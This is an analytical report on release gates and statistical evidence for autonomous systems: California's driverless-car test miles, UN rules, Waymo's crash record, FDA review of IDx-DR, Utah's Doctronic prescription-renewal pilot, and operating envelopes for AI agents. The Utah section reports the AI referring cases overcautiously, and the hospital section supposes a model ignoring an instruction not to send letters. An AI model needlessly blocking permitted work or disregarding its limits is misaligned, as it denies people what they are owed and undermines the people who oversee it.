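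A mileage cap limits the harm if the predicted crash rate is too low, though it doesn't make any mile safer. Suppose Waymo predicts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for a new release, and the true rate is 3. If the company stops the rollout at the third injury crash in the first million miles, it has a 58% chance of stopping this release. If the prediction were right, the chance would be only 3%. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they would cover the first million in days. The town's shuttle, at 200 three-mile trips a day, would need more than four years to drive that far.

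### California's test miles

A company in California goes through three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each of the first two stages, and heavy vehicles must complete 500,000. No other state requires a specific number of test miles, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, which must cover at least 14 areas according to the law firm Covington (2026).

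Suppose a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash. If the miles are independent, this rules out only rates above about 60 crashes per million miles, at 95% confidence. The American rate in 2022 was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page. The test therefore shows only that the car crashes less than about 18 times as often as human drivers do. Showing that it crashes no more often than they do would take about 908,000 crash-free miles.

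The crash figure for human drivers counts crashes that police recorded, while companies that run driverless vehicles must report even minor contacts. A fair comparison would count only the driverless crashes serious enough to appear in police records.

| Vehicle | Test miles in each stage | Crash rate ruled out by one crash-free stage | Extra miles for a listed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed | 10,000 | Above 300 per million miles | 10,000 |
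| Other light vehicle | 50,000 | Above 60 per million miles | 25,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | Above 6 per million miles | 250,000 |

The requirement is more useful for detecting very dangerous cars. A car that crashed as often as human drivers would have an 85% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. One that crashed ten times as often would have a 19% chance, and one that crashed 100 times as often would have almost no chance.

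California's regulation sets a sample size for testing but no maximum number of crashes or other failures. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to deploy driverless cars to report collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles from the previous year. The DMV approves a complete application if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk".

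The test miles must be driven on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". A company therefore can't test only on easy roads and then deploy everywhere, but the deployment rule doesn't set the share of miles for each condition. If the miles followed the town's mix of trips, only 2,500 of the 50,000 would be on wet nights. Driving those without a crash would rule out only wet-night rates above about 1,200 crashes per million miles. For heavy trucks, testing must also cover all the conditions in which the company intends to use the system, and up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in a stage can come from other places.

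For the town's shuttle, 50,000 miles would be about 16,700 trips, a little over half the number its own gate requires. If the shuttle counted as a low-speed vehicle, 10,000 miles would be only about 3,300 trips. If no serious failures occurred in those trips, that would be enough to rule out a serious failure rate above about nine per 10,000 trips.

A company that already has a permit needs an amendment for any of seven changes:

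- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles an hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, objected to a draft rule that would have required 250,000 more miles of driving whenever a company changed its hours or added a few local roads. The objection is reasonable for a few streets that resemble those already approved. It is weaker for a change in hours, because moving from day to night can change both the scenarios a vehicle encounters and how well its cameras work. The problem with the final rule is that it doesn't reserve the extra miles for the new condition. A company adding night service to a daytime service must drive the extra miles throughout its intended domain, so many of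 them could still be in daylight.

The list of changes that require new test miles doesn't include a new version of the driving software. A company could therefore retrain its system without repeating the test miles, although a retrained network may fail in different places. Changing the timetable would require 25,000 test miles. Waymo says it reviews safety-relevant updates anyway, but the mileage rule doesn't require new evidence for them.

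California also changed the data it collects during testing. Companies used to report every time a car left autonomous mode. The DMV concluded that these counts gave no meaningful insight into safety, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that many of the events were routine or precautionary. A test driver's intervention now counts only if it responds to a system failure that stops the software from driving reliably.

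This removes many irrelevant events, but companies must now decide what counts as a system failure. If a driver brakes because the software hasn't noticed a pedestrian, one company might report it as a failure while another calls it a precaution. To estimate how often the cars would fail without a driver, an assessor would need records of both the reported failures and the precautions.

After approval, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, hours or permitted weather, or require a person on board. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. It can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Deployment permits don't expire, and a company can have a restriction lifted by showing that it has dealt with the problem. The rules don't require it to pass a fixed statistical test first.

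Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must then inform the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. These notices can reveal dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused a crash. Police see only some violations, so the notices don't give a failure rate, but several about the same manoeuvre would be a good reason to test it directly.

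### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted global requirements for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Because countries certify vehicles in different ways, the requirements have two versions, UN Regulation 185 (number from GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a Global Technical Regulation.

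The January draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the adopted standard in similar terms. To show that a system meets it, the manufacturer needs four main kinds of evidence:

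1. A safety management system, which sets out how the company finds and controls risks throughout the product's life. Auditors must check it.
2. Tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, with evidence that the test environments are credible.
3. A safety case that connects this evidence to the claim that the system can drive safely.
4. Monitoring and reporting of how the vehicles perform in service.

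At a meeting in March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). One likely reason is that the same regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers, and tests suited to a city taxi would be little use for a motorway lorry. Siddartha Khastgir, who wrote the PAS 1883 checklist, calls the approach technology-neutral and independent of any particular use (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026).

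The human standard is also hard to turn into a pass mark. Police records give a crash rate for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo explains that calculating the rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and those figures aren't readily available. An assessor can still compare a system with a model of a careful driver one scenario at a time, as Waymo does in its collision avoidance tests, but this doesn't produce a limit on crashes per million miles.

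A manufacturer can tune its system to pass a fixed list of tests, but a safety case is harder to satisfy that way. However, two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same safety case because the rules contain no single numerical threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Countries can also add detail to the rules. China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

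Separate guidance, still in draft in mid-2026, contains some of the detail about operating conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) summarises this guidance, which covers ODDs and performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. For the shuttle, these might be an ordinary junction, a child running into the road and a broken camera. The guidance also covers tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence, and thresholds for the critical events that manufacturers must report. A statistical gate would also need the frequencies of these events.

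An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would change the safety case guidance's wording about conditions that bring "no new behaviours or traffic flows". The new wording would refer to traffic density and types of moving object, partly because an ODD doesn't define how traffic behaves. Drivers in two cities with the same roads and weather can behave quite differently at junctions, so matching ODDs would not be enough to apply evidence from one city to the other.

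### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts in this table were calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The 95% intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts and assume that the human crash rate is known without error.

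| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | about 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance, and the main weaknesses of the comparison don't seem large enough to explain them. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

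The benchmark also includes old cars, which protect people less well. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent-model cars, so newer vehicles alone can't explain the difference.

The overall reduction depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, and San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. The benchmark adjusts for which parts of a city the cars use but not for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages.

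The gains also differ by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes (88 instead of 169). Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The front-to-rear count includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, so it doesn't show how many better software could prevent.

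Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of its fatal crashes with those of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 275 million miles even with no deaths, and Waymo is just short of that. At the American fatality rate they used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

This record is encouraging but incomplete evidence about the release process. It shows that the releases Waymo approved were, taken together, much safer than average human driving on these streets, but rejected releases never carry passengers, so it can't show how often the process would stop a bad one. Pooling many software versions could also hide a recent decline in safety. If the latest 10 million miles had produced 30 injury crashes instead of the expected seven, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.76 per million miles,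 still 80% below the human rate.

### Floods and freeways

In November 2026, a Bay Area storm left two Waymo cars stuck. A stranded car can delay an ambulance without hitting another vehicle, so a comparison of crash rates may not count it.

The main fault was in how Waymo defined the operating region. Its approved conditions included all rain and set no maximum water depth, although a car that handles heavy rain well may still be unable to cross a flooded street. Waymo's criterion for impeded progress covers stranded cars and could have revealed the problem, but it uses target rates, and floods are too rare to change an average much. A flood can also strand many cars on the same evening, when emergency services most need clear roads. A limit on the number of cars stranded at once would address that danger better than an average over millions of miles.

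Waymo was allowed to use freeways until the November ban, but its published crash comparison excluded them because the company had driven too few miles there. The 82% reduction in injury crashes therefore applied only to ordinary streets. Waymo may have had other evidence about freeways, such as simulation results, but outsiders couldn't see a separate failure rate for them.

A statistical gate would have set a separate pass mark for freeways, which California's new mileage rule would not have done. The rule requires 25,000 more test miles, spread throughout the operating region, to add a type of road to a light vehicle's permit. Even if a company drove all of those miles on freeways without a crash, the result would rule out only crash rates above about 120 per million miles.

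## Release decisions for medical AI

Before a medical trial begins, the developer usually states what result the device has to reach, called the *performance goal*. California doesn't require this for a driverless car's test miles. The developer first writes down the device's *intended use*: which patients it is for, what condition it looks for, and where and by whom it will be used. The intended use is the operating region, and the patients who enrol are the sample.

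The sample is rarely a random draw from the people who will later use the device. Clinics volunteer for trials and patients have to consent, so good results in ten clinics may be weak evidence of how the device will perform in an eleventh with an older camera or sicker patients.

### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a doctor. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. The intended use covered adults aged 22 and over with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and specified which camera to use.

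In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten sites. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades served as the correct answers. The researchers had both a grade and a software result for 819 patients.

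| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: patients with the disease whom the software referred | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 82–92% |
| Specificity: patients without it whom the software cleared | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 87–92% |

Setting separate goals for patients with and without the disease prevents good results in the larger group from masking failures in the smaller one. Software that cleared everyone would have been right about 76% of these patients but would have missed every case of the disease.

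Both results beat their goals. The trial is good evidence that the device's true sensitivity is above 80%, but much weaker evidence that it is above 85%, because a device with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 of 198 cases about one time in five. For the lower end of the interval to reach 85% with the same observed sensitivity of 87.4%, the trial would have needed about 740 patients with the disease. If the same proportion of participants had the disease, that would mean about 3,100 people in total instead of 819.

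The researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Correcting for this changed the results only slightly, to 87.2% and 90.7%. The table also excludes 33 patients for whom the software gave no result, although the reading centre could grade their eyes. A clinic would normally send such patients to a specialist, so excluding them mostly undercounts unnecessary referrals rather than missed disease.

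### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has no single pass mark for AI devices. It reviewed IDx-DR as a new type of device, but most AI devices reach the market after the developer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The older device then serves as the benchmark, and performance can decline over a long chain of such comparisons.

Retraining creates a further problem, because the FDA authorised a particular version of the software. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

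1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining an eye-screening system to work with a second camera.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the measures and the minimum results.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the developer will control those risks.

The developer can release the retrained system without a new application if it reaches the minimum results. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. The changes must generally keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for a new camera wouldn't let the developer start screening children.

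Such a plan can fix the pass mark for a future version before the developer trains it. This is stricter than California's mileage rule, which doesn't require new test miles when a company retrains its cars. The protocol should limit how many times the developer can try to pass, as with the shuttle's repeated attempts, and require fresh test images so that the developer can't fit the system to the old ones.

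### Utah's three phases

Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions in Utah, under a programme in which the state waives some rules so that companies can test AI. A renewal costs $4. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national database of dispensed medicines. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician, but it can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

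Officials and the company signed the terms in October 2025. They appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which lists 192 medicines and three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to a pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
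| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Published accounts differ on whether the initial count of 250 applies to each class of medicine or to the whole system. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also applies the counts of 250 and 1,000 to each group of medicines. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 250 patients in all. The signed agreement supports Stanford's version, since it refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and then to the next 1,000, with no separate count for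 any class. The state can amend these terms in writing.

The agreement's list sorts the medicines into nine classes, so requiring 250 reviewed cases for each class would raise the total before release from 250 to 2,250. With 250 patients overall, there is an average of 1.3 per medicine. If 4% of patients want a blood thinner or another drug that prevents clots, phase one would include ten of them, and ten correct decisions would rule out only error rates above 26% for those drugs.

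Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that it would check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to check all of them.

The agreement names the measures to be used but doesn't set a minimum result on any of them for moving from one phase to the next. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) added that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, but it didn't give a number either. So Utah has a staged release in which officials decide case by case when the evidence is good enough. That lets them respond to unforeseen dangers, but it also lets them set the standard after seeing the results.

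One of the measures, the approval rate, could reward the wrong behaviour, because a system that approves more requests scores better whether or not the extra approvals are safe.

### What 250 cases can show

If physicians found no errors in the first 250 patients' renewals, the zero-failure rule would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%, with 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without an error, the limit would fall to 0.24%. But physicians would review the last 1,000 patients' renewals only after they had been sent to a pharmacy. If the error rate were 1.2%, about 12 of those patients would have received a wrong renewal.

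Phase three would find problems slowly. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and 1% were wrong, a 5% sample of 50 renewals would include none of the errors 61% of the time.

Before the pilot, the main published evidence about the system came from a different task. In its proposal, Doctronic cites its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That is four mismatches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.0% for the mismatch rate.

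Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months of the pilot, so they disagreed about 11 times as often as in the study. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind the 91%. The interval for disagreement would be about 4% to 16% with 100 recommended renewals, and about 7% to 12% with 500. Both intervals are well above 2%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

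The two figures measure different things, however. In the pilot, a physician reviewed what the AI had gathered and decided whether it justified a renewal, which it did in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The 99.2% from the urgent-care study is how often two treatment plans agreed. The standard for agreement seems to have been generous, because the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases. The earlier figure was therefore a poor guide to how often a physician would object to a renewal, but the drop doesn't show that the system got worse.

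The company now cites 97% agreement. This figure comes from sending disputed renewals to a second physician and counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. There is no report that renewals approved by the first physician were also reviewed again, so the second review could only raise the score. Suppose 5% of recommended renewals are unsafe, and each physician independently notices 80% of the unsafe ones and never objects to a safe one. The first physician would object to 4% of all renewals and the second would uphold the objection for 3.2%, giving 96.8% agreement when only 95% of the renewals are safe. A fairer check would also give the second physician a random sample of approved renewals, without revealing the first physician's verdicts.

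The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of these referrals overcautious. So out of every 100 requests, physicians thought the AI was too cautious in about nine and too quick to approve in between six and seven. Utah's officials welcome the caution and say they are in no hurry to reduce it.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients it now delays needlessly, but it would also change the system that physicians have been checking. If tuning removed all the overcautious referrals but also led the AI to approve one in ten of the cases it now rightly refers, about 2.3% of its approvals would be cases that should have gone to a physician. Under the agreement, the count of reviewed patients doesn't restart after such a change. An FDA-style change plan would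 at least set requirements for the tuned version in advance.

### What physician agreement leaves out

In the IDx-DR trial, the reading centre had better images than the software did, so it could find cases the software missed. In Utah, the physician judges a prescription renewal from the information the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician can make the same mistake.

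The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a record of dispensed medicines may lack information such as recent blood tests, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses, reactions to a single dose and notes from a hospital stay. Some of this information could reverse a decision. For example, metformin, a common diabetes drug on the drug list, leaves the body through the kidneys, so a prescriber needs to know how well the kidneys are working. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic say of the system's safeguards that "[r]ules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

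The memorandum argues that prescribing without a full record is less unusual than it sounds. Emergency doctors and telehealth companies often do it, and pharmacists in Utah can already give a patient a short emergency refill. But it concedes that those settings have other sources of information, such as a physical examination or a pharmacist who knows the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

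As a compromise, the office would require Doctronic to recommend, on a patient's first or second visit, sharing health records or taking a free video appointment, but the patient could refuse both and still get the renewal. The office reasoned that its list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the memorandum, which proposes blood tests for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone and current laboratory values for those on three drugs that prevent clots. At least for these drugs, renewal should require a recent test result, as the office itself proposed.

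It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, confirms that one drug was removed from the list but doesn't name it. Removing flecainide is a sensible way to narrow the AI's operating region, because a few hundred mixed cases could not have shown that the AI handles a rarely requested heart drug safely.

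According to the same slides, physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is useful because the AI can't be expected to match every physician on questions that divide them. But the AI's disagreements could be more harmful without being more frequent. For example, two physicians may differ over whether to wait for a routine cholesterol test, while the AI and a physician differ over a drug that could cause internal bleeding. Doctronic rates the risk of its disagreements with physicians on a published scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months the company had rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

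Finding errors that the AI and the physicians share requires following the patients. An assessor could compare hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses among Doctronic's patients with those of similar patients who renew prescriptions in the usual way. This comparison would also count the benefit to people who would otherwise have run out of medicine. The office says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits, since it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

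### The dispute and the review

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on an unsuitable treatment for years. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also rejected the idea that renewal is an administrative task.

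The state refused the next day. The Department of Commerce replied that practising clinicians had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so the service already met the standard of care. It invited the board to help review the results. Doctronic also pointed to physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

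This was a fair defence of phase one, provided the reviewing physicians had enough information. It does not apply to phase two, when the renewal reaches the pharmacy before a physician sees it. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to that step and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

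The state has since answered some of the criticism by forming a working group with the board and starting an independent review of results, which until then had come from Doctronic's own physicians. Stanford Law School had noted in March that no such review was planned. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

The most recent figures cover January to September and come from company data that journalists obtained. Nonalgorithmic reports 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the results for the state. Of the renewals reviewed so far, 13 raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI.

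Doctronic reports no adverse events, but with fewer than 600 completed renewals, that result could not rule out a rate of 0.5% even if patients reported every injury. The 13 safety concerns are harder to interpret without knowing how many renewals the physicians examined. The rate is at least 2.2% if the concerns all came from renewals the AI completed, or about 0.6% if the physicians examined all 2,317 requests.

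Utah expanded its programme in October before that review had finished. It added trials in acne care and in physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's original 12-month term ended on 24 October but could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in mid-November. The agreement waives only state rules, so it doesn't settle whether the FDA should also review the system as a medical device.

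The state could still turn the pilot into a statistical gate by setting a maximum rate of unsafe renewals before it lets renewals go out unreviewed. If it wanted 95% confidence that at most 1% were unsafe, it would need to review 299 renewals and find none unsafe, or about 470 and find one. If all 13 safety concerns counted as unsafe renewals, it would need to review more than 2,000, over three times as many as the AI completed in nine months.

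## General-purpose models released for one defined use

A general-purpose model can write code, answer legal questions and summarise medical notes, and nobody can test it on every task it might receive. An application that uses the model for a single task is easier to test. Its job is limited, like that of Utah's prescription service, so an assessor can define its operating region and sample from it.

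Suppose a hospital buys access to a supplier's model and uses it to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The hospital and its figures are invented.

### A separate assessment for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the ODD from driving to general-purpose models. Khlaaf argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without considering where people will use it. Such a model has too many possible uses for these audits to cover, and a good result in one may not carry over to another, just as a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf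 therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, even when one model serves them all.

The proposed ODD has five categories:

| Category | Examples in the taxonomy | For the letter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Human health, law, finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, human reviewers | Ward doctors, patients |
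| Vector (where a hazard enters) | Training data, input data, trained model, interface | An outdated medicine list in the record |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race | Patients who needed an interpreter |
| Assets | Data, computing equipment, money, staff | Patient records |

Assessors work through combinations of these categories, list the hazards and rate the severity and probability of each. Khlaaf gives the example of a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training images don't represent darker skin properly.

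The categories are better for finding hazards than for defining a permitted use. "Human health" covers both drafting a letter and choosing a treatment, so the hospital needs a much narrower description of the task. Khlaaf also leaves estimating probabilities to later work, and a release gate needs those estimates.

Khlaaf doubts that statistics of random failure suit software at all. A hardware part can break at random, but a software fault causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes such a fault at a Vietnamese bank. An agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. The fault wasn't random, but customers with affected names arrive unpredictably, so the bank could still estimate how often the agent would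 miss a match. That estimate wouldn't reveal the cause, so Khlaaf is right that engineers need other methods to find it.

General tests are still worth running first. If a model often invents facts when it summarises documents, the hospital can reject it before spending anything on a test with letters.

### What the operating region has to contain

A car's operating region mostly describes its surroundings, but an agent that can search records and use other software also needs limits on what it may do.

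| What to settle | The hospital's first draft |
|---|---|
| Task | Drafting discharge letters in English for adults on general wards |
| Users | Ward doctors trained to use the assistant |
| Data | The patient's record for this stay, with medicine and allergy lists |
| Tools | Read-only record search and the hospital's drug reference |
| Permitted actions | Writing and revising a draft, but not sending letters, prescribing or editing records |
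| Approvals | A doctor reads, corrects and signs every letter |
| When to stop or hand over | Medicine lists conflict, a document is missing, or the draft is unfinished after 20 steps |
| Version | One model version, one set of instructions and one tool configuration |

The hospital should enforce as many of these limits as possible outside the model. The model may ignore an instruction not to send letters, but it can't send them if it has no access to the mail system.

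The approval row needs to specify the doctor's role. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for a "human in the loop", including correcting errors and taking responsibility. A doctor who signs 40 letters at the end of a shift without reading them takes responsibility for the letters but doesn't correct any errors in them.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* formalises such a region as an *operational envelope*, which specifies the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how independently the agent may act. For example, a bank's compliance agent may report a suspicious transaction but not approve a loan, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them.

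The envelope has four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person approves every action. At the next, a person approves the agent's plan. At the third, the agent acts within set limits and asks for help when unsure. At the highest, it acts alone and reports afterwards. The letter assistant belongs at the lowest level. Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass rate, but engineers have to choose the numbers.

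Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, organise the limits by when the information needed to check them becomes available:

1. Before the agent observes its surroundings, the first layer checks its plan against the user's request and the rules.
2. The second layer checks whether current conditions are inside the ODD. It also sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint.
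3. The third layer monitors and corrects the agent's actions as they happen.

In one example, a care robot has to visit three residents' rooms. The first layer rejects a plan to enter during rest hours, the second blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and the third makes the robot wait when a resident enters the corridor. If a layer detects a problem, the system can revise the plan, stop safely or hand over to a person.

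Each layer's guarantee assumes that the earlier layers' guarantees hold, so engineers can multiply the probabilities. If the first layer's guarantee holds with probability 0.95, the second's with probability 0.94 given the first, and the third's with probability 0.96 given both, the whole task is safe with probability 0.857.

Bensalem and colleagues prove that an agent needs at least three separate stages of checking, but the proof depends on their premises, such as the rule that a plan needs authorisation before the agent observes anything. They report no test of the design, and their numbers are illustrative. One formula that they present as a lower limit on safety is an upper limit. For the robot it gives 0.830, but the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. Multiplying the probabilities should also give 0.826, but it gives 0.857 because the inputs are inconsistent.

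The operational envelope has no proof of safety, and the experiments tested only a way of generating scenarios for it. Scenarios based on a formal ontology of each industry covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented personas. The ontology had no statistically significant advantage in coverage over plain instructions or retrieved text, and it didn't help detect deliberately inserted faults. The software that would run the tests and enforce the verdict is still a proposal. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate required for approval. One of the two authors founded the company that develops the platform.

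### From steps to finished letters

Suppose the assistant takes 20 steps to write a letter, such as finding the admission note and comparing two medicine lists. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and a correct letter needs all 20, the assistant gets only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of letters right. To get 95% of letters right, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% at each step.

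Real steps are seldom independent, so a 95% success rate per step is consistent with a wide range of results for whole letters. The share of correct letters could be as low as zero, if every letter contains exactly one failed step, or as high as 95%, if all the failures occur in the same 5% of letters. A later step may also repair an earlier mistake. The hospital should therefore grade finished letters and use the results for individual steps to find out where mistakes begin.

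### A gate for answers that vary

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes a release gate for agents that can respond differently to the same input:

1. Testers run the agent several times on each scenario and grade every run.
2. They calculate a confidence interval, usually 95%, for the pass rate in each scenario.
3. A scenario passes if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".
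4. Testers measure coverage: the shares of tools, decision paths, internal states, extreme input values and supported models that the tests have reached.
5. The gate deploys the agent if every scenario passes and coverage reaches a set minimum. It blocks the agent if any scenario fails, and refers all other cases to a person.

Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, so the scenario passes.

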